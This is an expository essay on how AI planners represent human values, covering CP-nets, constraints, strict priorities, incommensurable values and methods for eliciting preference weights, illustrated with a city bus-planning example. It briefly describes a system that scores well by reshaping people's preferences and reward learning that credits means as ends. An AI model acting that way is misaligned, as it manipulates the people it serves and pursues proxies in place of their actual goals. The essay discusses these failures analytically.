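A CP-net leaves a pair of outcomes unranked when the stated preferences don't settle which is better. For example, if a resident prefers fast buses to slow ones and cheap buses to expensive ones, and neither preference depends on the other, the CP-net doesn't rank a fast, expensive bus against a slow, cheap one.

The number of pairs the net leaves unranked grows quickly as features are added. With independent yes-or-no features, the net ranks a pair of outcomes only if one is at least as good as the other on every feature. With ten such features, it ranks 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or about 11%. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) proves that independent features leave the most pairs unranked, and that each real dependency between features lets the net rank at least one more pair. The additive score works best when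 features are independent, and its weights then settle all these comparisons.

Two outcomes can be unranked for different reasons. In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) imagine a town that forbids dogs, lets residents choose whether to keep cats, and has no rule about bobcats. Having a cat and not having one are equally good, but having a bobcat and not having one are unranked because nobody has considered it. Outcomes can also be unranked because a person hasn't said how to trade one feature off against another. This is usually easier to fix, since the person has already stated a preference on each feature and only needs to combine them. Someone may also leave two outcomes unranked because the values involved seem impossible to compare, and asking more questions might not resolve this.

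### Constraints and strict priorities

Under a constraint such as the legal minimum of 4 points for step-free access, the planner finds the plan with the highest U(x) among those with f3(x) ≥ 4. This rule is easy to state, but it excludes a plan with 3.9 points however good the plan is otherwise. Raising access from 4 to 10 points increases U(x) only if U(x) also includes access.

A constraint also gives no guidance once it is broken. In Calegari and colleagues' town, a house should have no dog, but if it has one, it should have a fence. If it has no dog, it should have no fence. A CP-net can represent all three rules. It ranks a house with neither first, then one with only a fence, one with both, and one with only a dog. A plain constraint against dogs would treat the last two alike. Another option is a *soft constraint*, which gives each combination a number for how well it satisfies a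 requirement. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) notes that people often find it more natural to state preferences without such numbers.

A *strict priority*, also called a lexicographic preference, ranks outcomes by the most important feature and uses the next one only to break ties. If step-free access comes first, then speed, then low cost, the plans from the first section rank Q, R, P, because their access scores are 8, 5 and 2. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, a weighted sum can reproduce any such ranking:

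U(x) = 121·access + 11·speed + low cost

The largest possible total from speed and low cost is 120, so it can never outweigh one point of access.

If features vary continuously, no utility function can represent a ranking that gives one feature strict priority over another. Suppose safety comes first and speed second. At each level of safety, the utilities of a slow and a fast outcome mark the ends of an interval, and intervals for different levels cannot overlap. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains, which is impossible because there are more levels of safety than fractions. Strict priority is also impractical, because two plans rarely tie exactly on a finely measured feature, so speed would rarely affect the choice. A planner that put safety first might accept a journey ten times as long to reduce the risk of injury by one in a billion. Rounding safety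 into broad bands would let speed matter again, but a tiny change in safety could then move a plan into a different band and outweigh any difference in speed.

People often allow exceptions to rules that sound absolute. In an earlier paper with the same title as the SEP-net summary, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. They gave participants 25 scenarios set in a deli, a bathroom and an airport, and analysed 301 people's answers. For example, someone who has dropped a soup spoon can probably get another without waiting, but someone who wants a soda probably can't. The researchers also asked about the length of the delay, the benefit to the person cutting, and what would happen if everyone could do the same.

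A SEP-net fitted to the judgments predicted 78.7% of them correctly. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, had the same accuracy, and three other methods scored between 71% and 77%. The SEP-net's main advantage over XGBoost is therefore that people can read and correct its tables. The study describes what people think is acceptable, and a developer might have good reason to overrule their judgments. But it suggests that a constraint copied from a rule as people usually state it will forbid some actions they would allow.

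### Combining wishes with ethical priorities

One CP-net can represent a person's preferences and another a community's ethical priorities. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, argue for keeping the two separate, because different people can then supply them and the developer can decide how to combine them. In slides on an earlier version of the idea, Rossi proposed merging them and giving the moral ordering priority, so that preferences would count only where they were consistent with it.

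Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, describe a procedure that allows some compromise:

1. The system measures the distance between the two CP-nets.
2. If the distance is below a threshold, the system follows the person's preferences.
3. Otherwise it works down the person's ranking until it finds a decision close enough to the ethical priorities, using a second threshold.

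Loreggia and colleagues define the distance between two nets by comparing how the nets rank each pair of outcomes. A pair adds 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways, 0 if they rank it the same way or both leave it unranked, and a penalty of at least 0.5 but less than 1 if only one net ranks it. Dividing the total by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks gives a distance from 0 to 1.

Suppose the city's ethical priorities rank day above night, to protect people's sleep, and quiet above fast at all hours. Carla's original net and the city's net order four of the six pairs the same way. They order fast and quiet buses by day in opposite ways, which adds 1 to the distance. Only Carla's net ranks a fast bus by day against a quiet bus at night, which adds 0.5 at the lowest penalty. The distance is therefore 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. With a first threshold of 0.2, the system would look for a compromise.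 If the second threshold allowed only the ethically best outcome, the system would skip Carla's favourite, the fast bus by day, and choose her second choice, the quiet bus by day.

Checking every pair is too slow for large nets, so Loreggia and colleagues propose two approximations. One turns each net into a complete ranked list, taking the features in a shared order, and calculates from the tables how many pairs the lists order differently. In the example, the lists differ on one pair out of six, or about 0.17. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so the system would follow Carla's wishes after all.

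Loreggia and colleagues tested the approximations on 1,000 randomly generated nets of each size from two to nine features. With nine features, the exact distance took about 33 seconds to compute and the approximations 27 milliseconds. The researchers report an average error of no more than 10%. When they used the approximations to tell which of two nets was closer to a third, the list method was wrong about 9% of the time and the other approximation about 13%. They used random nets because they lacked real data, so the errors could be larger or smaller for people's actual preferences.

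A bigger problem is that the distance counts all disagreements equally, however serious they are. Suppose two nets with ten yes-or-no features differ in only one table row, which belongs to the last feature in the order, and that feature has two parents. The list method gives a distance of 128 / 523,776, or about 0.0002. The person's preferences would pass any realistic first threshold, even though that row might concern whether to block a fire exit when a building is full. A developer who wants to rule something out completely should therefore also add a constraint.

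*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) takes the stricter view that ethical principles should override a person's preferences whenever they conflict. Another paper with the same title reports an experiment in which following the principles did not significantly worsen decisions by the person's own standards. That is encouraging, but the effect must depend on how much the principles and preferences conflict, and it could be large for someone whose favourite options are mostly unethical.

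Rossi and Mattei also describe a system that learns its limits from examples. A parent might mark which films a child may watch, and the system would learn one policy from those examples and another that maximises the child's ratings. The designer then sets the weight of each policy. This avoids drawing up a CP-net, but the examples may not cover an unusual film.

### Choosing a form

The forms differ in how many questions people have to answer and in which answers would show that a form is wrong. The table is for outcomes with twenty yes-or-no features.

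| Form | What it needs | An answer that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive score | 19 free weights | A choice reverses when a feature that both options share changes |
| Multiplicative score | 20 constants | One pair of features are complements and another pair are substitutes |
| Generalised additive score, ten groups of three | Up to 80 numbers | Someone prefers one of two lotteries that give every group the same chances |
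| CP-net, at most two parents per feature | Up to 75 table rows, each with one preference | A row's preference reverses when a feature that isn't a parent changes |
| Strict priorities | An order of the features and a preferred value for each | Someone gives up a higher feature to gain several lower ones |

These counts understate the differences in effort. Each row of a CP-net takes one simple question, while the numbers in a score require questions about trade-offs or gambles, and estimating them from imperfect answers is a separate problem. But a CP-net provides less information because it leaves so many pairs unranked. *On middle grounds for preference statements* describes weighted sums as restrictive, and CP-nets as perhaps more convincing but harder to compute with.

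A developer can reasonably start with an additive score, plus a constraint for anything truly unacceptable, and then look for reversals. For example, the developer asks Carla to choose between a fast bus and a quiet bus by day, then between the same buses at night. If her answer changes, the developer repeats both questions later, since one reversal could be a mistake. If the reversal persists, time and bus type need their own group or an arrow between them, while the other features can stay additive.

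The developer can test a constraint by offering people a large gain in exchange for a small breach. If they accept, the constraint was probably a strong preference, which a large weight would represent better. But they may be wrong to accept, in which case the constraint should stay as a rule imposed on them rather than a record of what they prefer.

An additive score can fit every recorded answer and still be wrong. If the developer asks Carla only about daytime buses, her answers will fit a score that always rates faster buses higher, and the planner will send fast, loud buses past her house at night. The questions need to cover the different conditions under which the planner will be used, including ones that nobody expects to matter.

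## Values that a ranking of outcomes does not capture

The developer could fix Carla's score by asking her about night buses, but similar questions may not help with some other values. People care whether someone kept a promise while bringing about an outcome, they sometimes can't say which of two goods matters more, and they use words like "cruel" that no list of measurements defines.

### Promises and consent

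Suppose the city promised Mill Road residents that it would keep their bus stop, and plan P removes the stop. The promise, like the hospital stop, isn't in the feature library, so Ana's score for P is 6.4 whether or not the city made the promise. Yet she may think that removing the stop wrongs the residents only if the city promised to keep it.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. It usually values a course of action by adding up rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a sum can't easily express a wish to keep a promise unless the state already includes the relevant history.

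A natural way to account for promises is to include history in the feature library, since an outcome can include what the city said before the first bus ran. The developer might add a feature that counts broken promises and deduct points for each one. Rewarding kept promises would be worse, because a planner could then raise its score by making and keeping pointless ones.

Representing consent can make the library of features grow quickly. It matters whether the city asked people, whether it asked before deciding, whether it told them the relevant facts, and whether they were free to refuse. That makes four yes-or-no features per neighbourhood, or twenty for five neighbourhoods. Adding up the four features wouldn't work, because consent given under threat isn't three-quarters of real consent. The developer could merge them into one feature called "valid consent", but defining that feature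 would take most of the effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest more compact tools, such as reward machines, which keep track of the stage a task has reached and give rewards accordingly, but the developer still has to know which parts of the history matter.

A bigger problem is that other features can now outweigh a broken promise. If Ana's score deducts 1.5 points for it, P falls to 4.9, below Q's 5.4. But a version of P with a speed of 9 instead of 8 scores 5.5 after the deduction, so one more point of speed puts P ahead of Q despite the broken promise. Deducting more than 10 points would prevent this, because the other features can't contribute more than 10. But the planner would still break its promise to Mill Road to avoid breaking two promises elsewhere. Many people would object that the city owes it to Mill Road to keep this promise, and that keeping it isn't just a contribution to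 a citywide total.

A constraint avoids these trades by excluding every plan that breaks a promise. But it leaves no acceptable plan when two promises conflict, and it makes no allowance for emergencies. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a promise excludes some competing reasons but not all. For example, a promise to keep the Mill Road stop excludes a faster commute as a reason to remove it, but not a gas leak beneath it. A constraint with a list of exceptions comes close to this. Defenders of scores can also point out that people do trade some duties, as when someone misses a promised lunch to drive a neighbour to hospital.

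### When neither plan is better

Some duties are hard to weigh against each other. Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* gives the example of a duty to keep promises and a requirement not to cause unnecessary pain. People may agree that both matter and still be unable to say which matters more in a given case.

Philosophers call such values *incommensurable*, but they use the word in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains the weaker sense, in which someone can rank two things but can't say how much better one is. This isn't a problem for a profile that only needs an order. In the stronger sense, which Raz used, the two things can't be ranked at all.

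The *small-improvement argument* is meant to show that incommensurability in the stronger sense exists. Suppose Dev, another resident, has a long commute and a sister who uses a wheelchair.

1. Dev judges that P (8, 6, 2) is neither better nor worse than Q (5, 4, 8).
2. The city finds a small saving that turns P into P+, with vector (8, 6.5, 2). Dev judges P+ better than P.
3. Dev still doesn't judge P+ better than Q.
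4. If P and Q were equally good, anything better than P would also be better than Q. P+ is better than P but not better than Q, so P and Q aren't equally good.

If Dev's judgments are correct, P is neither better than Q, worse than Q, nor equal to it. No utility function can represent this, because it assigns each outcome a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post, explains the argument using Chang's example of Mozart and Michelangelo, and a very bad composer called Talentlessi. Michelangelo is clearly more creative than Talentlessi. Chang argues that no single small improvement to Talentlessi could make the two impossible to compare, so we could improve him step by step until he equals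 Mozart, and Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. The argument is hard to trust because it resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time. The dispute matters little for a bus planner, because both views imply that no plan is best and that the plans are not exactly equal.

The third step is the easiest to doubt, because one plan may really be better for Dev even if he hasn't worked out which. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, denies that the hard cases are cases of ignorance, but a developer can't easily tell from Dev's answers whether neither plan is better or he just doesn't know which one is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments as evidence that people's preferences are incomplete. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that about half the participants in one pair of experiments made choices that didn't fit standard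 models of rational preference. Those experiments studied people who were uncertain, so the results are weak evidence about conflicts between values.

Whatever the explanation, the developer can record a range of admissible weights instead of a single set. One plan then counts as better than another only if it scores higher under every set of weights in the range. Suppose Dev gives low cost a weight of 0.2 and accepts any weight for speed from 0.4 to 0.6, with the remainder going to step-free access. The scores at the two ends of the range are:

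| Plan | Speed 0.4, access 0.4 | Speed 0.6, access 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| P+ | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Q | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| R | 5.0 | 4.6 |

This reproduces Dev's judgments. P+ beats P at both ends of the range, but neither P nor P+ beats Q at both ends. The planner can discard P and R, since P+ beats them throughout the range, and leave Dev to choose between P+ and Q. The method still requires exact endpoints for the range, and Dev may have no reason to accept a weight of 0.40 but not 0.39.

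Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would want a good assistant to leave the choice to Dev and help him make an informed decision, without claiming to know which plan is better. This works for one important decision, but a planner that makes thousands of small routing choices can't stop to ask about each one.

Undecided choices can also add up to a bad result. Suppose Dev has P+ and the planner swaps it for Q, which is no worse than P+. It then swaps Q for P, which is no worse than Q, and Dev ends up with a worse plan than he started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a remedy from recent work in decision theory, which is never to accept an option worse than one already turned down. The planner would refuse P because it had given up P+. To follow this rule, it has to remember its earlier choices, so history becomes relevant again.

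Admissible weights don't help with values that people refuse to trade at all. Raz argued that being unwilling to exchange a friendship for money is part of being a friend. Any positive weight on money, however small, implies that some sum would be enough to make the exchange worthwhile.

### What words like "cruel" add

A preference records that someone ranked one option above another, but not why. Li explains the problem using moral philosophy's distinction between thin concepts such as "good", which evaluate something but barely describe it, and thick concepts such as "cruel" and "honest", which do both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are thin and therefore a poor guide to new cases. For example, two annotators might both reject an answer, one because it mocks the user and the other because it is too long. Their recorded preferences are the same, but they would probably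 disagree about a short answer that mocks the user.

The developer could add cruelty or dignity to the feature library, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that observable features can capture such concepts. Even judging whether an action is helpful means working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it. Dignity is at least as hard to judge. Suppose two bus plans both score 8 for step-free access, but one makes wheelchair users book a day ahead and wait for the driver to lift them aboard. Measuring the ramps wouldn't show that this is humiliating.

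A defender of this approach can answer that a feature's value may come from a judge's opinion instead of a measuring instrument. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) defines one answer as preferred to another under a principle if it follows that principle better. Counting characters is enough to compare answers under a principle such as "maximize output length". In the paper's experiments, a language model makes the judgments. A developer could also use a language model to score outcomes for dignity.

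This reply succeeds if the judge understands the concept. Li describes a 2024 study by Khamassi and colleagues in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could identify values such as human dignity when matching statistical patterns was enough, but failed in ambiguous situations that required understanding causes and intentions. Language models have improved a lot since then, so a developer would need to test a current model before using it as the judge.

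### Whose standard an annotator applies

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that much of the data used to train language models doesn't record annotators' own wishes. Annotators instead judge, at developers' request, how well an answer follows the instructions or whether it is harmless. These judgments can differ from what annotators themselves would like. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted short stories, even if many would also say that the model shouldn't do it.

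Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are evidence about people's values and shouldn't be the target. An AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, for example. A general assistant should respect a user's deeper values as well as their immediate requests, and might refuse to help that user harm someone else. People can agree on such standards without agreeing on a single scale for everything they value. Where they can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the standards people would hypothetically accept, or letting each group run its own system if that system has little effect on others. Neither suggestion is much help when a system seriously affects people who reject its standards.

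Another reason not to treat preferences as the target is that they change, sometimes because of the system meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a test based only on expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. If the city runs no step-free buses for ten years, wheelchair users may arrange their lives without buses and stop asking for access. A planner that relied on their current preferences would treat the lack of access as a success.

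Defenders of preferences have a good reply to part of this. Negotiating standards requires people to say which ones they prefer. Bridgers, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that an action can't be in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions, though she adds that the human input should probably go beyond preference judgments. Standards also conflict, and an assistant that can't be both fully helpful and fully harmless needs some way to weigh the two, which an additive score provides. Economists often use "preference" to mean a judgment that includes everything the person thinks is relevant, including moral commitments. Preferences in this broad sense are much harder to collect, because a quick choice between two answers is unlikely to reflect all of that. The broader definition also doesn't solve the problem of preferences that have adapted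 to bad conditions.

### How often researchers define values

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) suggests that alignment researchers rarely discuss these objections. The review started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback and found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. It sorted these by citation count, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

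They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82%, while 9% based values on principles. Of the papers, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 91% didn't specify whose values they meant.

Disagreement among the annotators makes the 79% figure less certain. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, with a kappa of only 0.22 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, with a kappa of 0.47. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but the figures they list for individual questions average about 70%.

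The choice of papers also affects the results, because work that cites the main papers on learning from human feedback is likely to use preferences. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into the method. The sample therefore can't show how all alignment researchers think about values. A paper on training reward models faster may also not need to define values. The missing definitions matter more when researchers or companies claim that a system is aligned with human values. One of the four starting papers claimed only that its method aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers.

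### Sorting values by how well they fit

An additive score represents values well when people are willing to trade them off against each other and give similar answers each time they are asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade quality against cost or time against comfort. Most of a bus planner's decisions involve similar trade-offs.

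Consent, promises and basic rights fit better as constraints, provided that someone writes down the exceptions and decides what happens when two constraints conflict. These constraints may take priority over what people want. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues for a non-negotiable floor and accepts that it would rule out many actual preferences. A good judge can score dignity, and the city can also set constraints that ban the worst indignities, but a proxy such as ramp height is likely to miss what matters.

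A ranking of outcomes represents friendship and loyalty badly because it treats them as exchangeable for other goods, which misrepresents them. It also works badly for preferences that the system is changing, since the system can score well by changing what people want. It handles hard choices like Dev's only in part, because the planner can narrow the options but someone still has to choose.

The wish to have a say in a decision fits a ranking of outcomes worst of all. If the residents of Mill Road want the city to consult them, the city has to ask them before it chooses a plan, even if a planner could correctly predict their answers.

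## Finding out how much each feature matters to a person

For the trade-offs that an additive score represents well, the developer still has to find the weights. Ana doesn't think of her preferences as numbers like 0.6, but the developer can ask her how much of one feature she would give up for more of another, or infer the weights from her choices between plans.

### Asking for the weights directly

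*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. A trade-off question asks for that amount. For example, the developer describes a bus plan that scores 8 for speed and 4 for low cost, and a second plan that has the same step-free access but scores only 7 for speed. The developer then asks Ana what low-cost score would make the second plan just as good as the first. If she says 7, one point of speed is worth three points of low cost to her. If a point of access is also worth the same to her as a point of low cost, her weights must be 0.6 for speed, 0.2 for low cost and 0.2 for access.

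Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a similar question from health economics, which is how many years in a state such as blindness would be as good as one year in full health. Someone who answers two years values a year of blindness at half a year of full health.

Many people find exact exchange rates hard to give. *Swing weighting* asks about whole ranges instead. *Comparing Discrete Choice Experiment with Swing Weighting to Estimate Attribute Relative Importance*, a study of lung cancer patients' preferences, describes the steps:

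1. The researcher fixes a worst and a best level for each feature.
2. The person ranks the improvements from worst to best, called swings, by how much each one matters to them.
3. The top swing gets 100 points, and the person rates the others against it.
4. The researcher divides each swing's points by the total to get its weight.

If every feature of the bus plans runs from 0 to 10, Ana gives speed 100 points and the other two about 33 each, which again produces weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. This works only if she means that a swing with 33 points matters a third as much as one with 100. Some researchers treat the method only as a way to rank features.

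### Why "how important is cost?" needs a range

The question "how important is cost?" has no definite answer without a range of costs. Suppose each point of low cost stands for £1 million a year. If the city's plans range from 0 to 10 on low cost, going from the worst to the best adds 2 to Ana's score. If they range only from 5 to 6, it adds 0.2. Going from 3 to 8 on speed adds 3. So if speed gets 100 points for importance, cost should get 67 in the first case and 7 in the second, even though Ana cares about money equally in both.

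When people rate how important a feature is, they don't seem to account for how widely its outcomes range. Fischer (1995) ran two experiments on this in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. Importance ratings should have risen with the range of outcomes, but they didn't respond to it.

The error matters when software rescales each feature so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 10. If the plans differ in cost by at most £1 million, that difference now covers the whole scale from 0 to 10, so a weight of 0.2 makes £1 million count as much as £10 million did before.

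The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) defines a local scale as one whose ends come from the available options. A global scale has ends that analysts choose independently of those options. Global scales suit an AI planner better because the planner keeps producing new plans. On a local scale, one unusually expensive plan would stretch the range and change how much £1 million counts in every comparison.

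### Learning weights from choices

Direct methods ask people how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Morton points out that outsiders can't observe strength of preference, but they can observe choices. Each choice also narrows down the possible weights. Ana's ranking of the three bus plans gives three inequalities:

| Ana's choice | What it implies about her weights |
|---|---|
| P over Q | 3w1 + 2w2 ≥ 6w3 |
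| P over R | 5w1 ≥ 3w2 + 3w3 |
| Q over R | 2w1 + 3w3 ≥ 5w2 |

In the first row, P is ahead by three points on speed and two on low cost, and Q is ahead by six on access. The second row is the sum of the first and third, so the choice between P and R added no information.

We can picture each set of non-negative weights that add up to 1 as a point in a triangle. Each inequality rules out the points on one side of a straight line through the triangle. Ana's answers leave about 19% of the area.

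Her weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are still possible, but so are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). To tell them apart, the developer can make up a plan T with vector (6, 8.5, 4.5). Under the first set of weights, P scores 6.4 and T scores 6.2. Under the second, P scores 6.0 and T scores 6.25. If Ana chooses P, her weight for speed must be at least 0.56, which rules out the second set.

This question separates the two candidates, but it may not narrow down the whole set much. If Ana chooses P, her answer rules out only 17% of the remaining area. Comparing P with a plan that scores (7, 8.2, 4.2) would be better, because her answer would show whether her weight for speed is above or below about 0.69, which splits the remaining area almost exactly in half.

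### Choosing the next question

Shi and Knox's method chooses questions this way for any number of features. It finds a point near the centre of the remaining region of possible weights and makes up two outcomes that would be equally good if that point gave the true weights. The person says which outcome is better, and the method discards all the weights that would make the other one better. It repeats these steps until the region is small enough.

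The number of questions grows in proportion to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the starting region, and ε is the error the developer will accept. With R = 1 and ε = 0.01, going from 3 features to 20 takes about nine times as many questions. With 3 features, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 takes only about 40% more questions.

The centre can be defined as the *analytic centre*, which depends on distances from the edges of the region, or the *volumetric centre*, which uses a criterion based on volume. Shi and Knox expect the analytic centre to be good enough in most cases, but they prefer the volumetric centre when answers are very expensive to collect, because it removes more of the region per question. Since the outcomes are invented, the developer can also round the numbers or move both outcomes closer to ones the person knows.

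The method's main weakness is that it treats every answer as correct. Suppose Ana misreads the question and chooses T over P. The method discards every set of weights that gives speed more than 0.56, including her own. Her later answers can't reveal the mistake, because each question splits the remaining region and either answer leaves some weights that fit. She would keep choosing the faster plan, and the estimate for speed would approach 0.56 but never reach her actual weight of 0.6. Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that answers never conflict, but here it means that the mistake goes undetected.

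### Allowing for mistakes

The *Bradley–Terry model* treats each answer as evidence instead of proof. It assumes that the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference in their scores:

Pr(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

The probability of choosing A is 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. With Ana's weights, P is 0.2 ahead of T, so she would choose P about 55% of the time. With weights of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), she would choose P 44% of the time. A single choice of P therefore favours the first set of weights over the second only slightly.

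The *likelihood* of a set of weights is the probability it gives to all the answers the person actually gave. If the answers are independent, the developer multiplies their probabilities together:

| Weights | P over Q | P over R | Q over R | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.28 |

Both sets of weights fit all three choices, but the first makes them more probable. The developer looks for the weights that make the choices most probable. When the answers come from many people, the developer also has to settle their disagreements, which is a separate problem.

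The size of the weights now matters as well as their direction. Multiplying Ana's weights by five leaves her ranking unchanged but raises the likelihood of her answers from 0.43 to 0.98, because larger gaps between the options' scores imply fewer mistakes. If a set of weights agrees with all her answers, scaling it up always raises the likelihood further, so the developer has to limit the size of the weights.

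Under this model, inconsistent answers provide information about how strongly a person prefers one option to another. If Ana compares P and T on 20 separate occasions and chooses P 11 times, the estimated gap is ln(11/9), or about 0.2. If she never made mistakes, she would choose P every time, whether the gap was 0.2 or 2.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows why it matters how much more a person values one outcome than another. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky action is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. Someone who compares the outcomes without error ranks them in the same order in both cases, so their choices can't show whether to take the risk. To find out, the developer would need to observe some mistakes or ask the person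 about the gamble itself.

The accuracy of the estimates therefore depends on the assumption about how people make mistakes. If Ana is tired and looks only at speed, her mistakes will consistently favor speed, and the model will overestimate how much she cares about it.

### Asking about particular features

A choice between two plans doesn't show which features decided it. In one method for finding out, from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), participants chose between two options, compared them feature by feature, and described which features had mattered. The method assumes that unmentioned features made no difference to the choice. It then adds comparisons in which the two options swap their values on those features, and records the same choice for each.

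For example, Ana might say that she chose P over Q because P was faster. Swapping the two plans' low-cost scores changes P to (8, 4, 2) and Q to (5, 6, 8). The method assumes that she would still choose the faster plan, and she would, by 6.0 to 5.8. But someone with weights of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) could also choose P over Q and mention only speed. That person would score the new plans 5.5 and 6.0, so the method would record a choice that they wouldn't make.

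In simulations with mushrooms described by six features, the method needed fewer comparisons than learning from overall choices alone, especially when only one feature mattered. Peng and colleagues also tested it on 36 people, 12 for each type of question. It again learned more accurate scores, and answering didn't take significantly longer than making overall choices. But the researchers gave participants formulas for how tasty each mushroom was, so the study doesn't show how well people can explain their own preferences.

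In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) direct questions at features whose importance is still unclear after earlier teaching. For example, someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might keep the mug away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. Both distances are already in the feature library, so this problem differs from noticing that a feature is missing.

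The method starts from a diagnosis that sorts features into three groups. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones, and makes no assumption about the unsettled ones. It then picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, usually a choice between two movements that differ on an unsettled feature. If it also tells the person to focus on that feature, it calculates the Bradley–Terry probability from the unsettled features alone.

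In simulations, the new starting assumptions improved the robot's learned behaviour over the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 set-ups. The largest gain in any set-up was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the new assumptions and the instructions each significantly improved the results, and they worked better together. The instructions also made the questions easier to answer. But the researchers told participants what the robot should achieve and gave the method a correct diagnosis of which features were unsettled. In the simulations, when the diagnosis wrongly marked a well-taught feature as unsettled, the robot did worse at first because the method discarded what it had learned about that feature.

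The instructions can also hurt performance if they continue for too long. In simulations with one unsettled feature, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Someone who judges only the distance from people gives no information about how to trade that distance off against the distance from the laptop. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

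### When people change their answers

People may also answer the same question differently on different days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over up to two weeks.

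When a comparison was repeated, people changed their answers about 6–20% of the time on average. They were less consistent when some features favored one patient and some favored the other, and when the two patients' estimated scores were close, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But people who used more features or took longer to answer were also less consistent, even after the researchers accounted for how close the scores were.

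These figures are a problem for the method of cutting the region in half, whose questions are near ties by design. If each answer has an independent 6% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten answers are all correct is about 54%. If the error rate is 20%, that chance is about 11%.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions increased. They then compared 153 people whose answers and models were both relatively unstable with 147 people for whom both were relatively stable. A Bradley–Terry model trained on each person's choices made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the unstable group. For that group, errors also grew over time in three of four tests.

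Some of these changes may be improvements. Many participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what they thought mattered. A developer should trust their earlier answers in the first case and their later ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so developers also need to ask people for their reasons. The study used members of the public, and doctors might be more consistent. It also lasted only days, and preferences might change more over several years.

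### When people choose something as a means

Even consistent choices can mislead a developer, because people often choose things for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she loves ice cream and chose vegetables to stay healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

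A common way of learning rewards from comparisons confuses these cases. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge each clip only by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues assume that people also count the rewards they expect afterwards. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of single steps that link every situation, the method credits each situation with all the rewards expected to follow from it, so a means to a goal gets credit for the goal itself.

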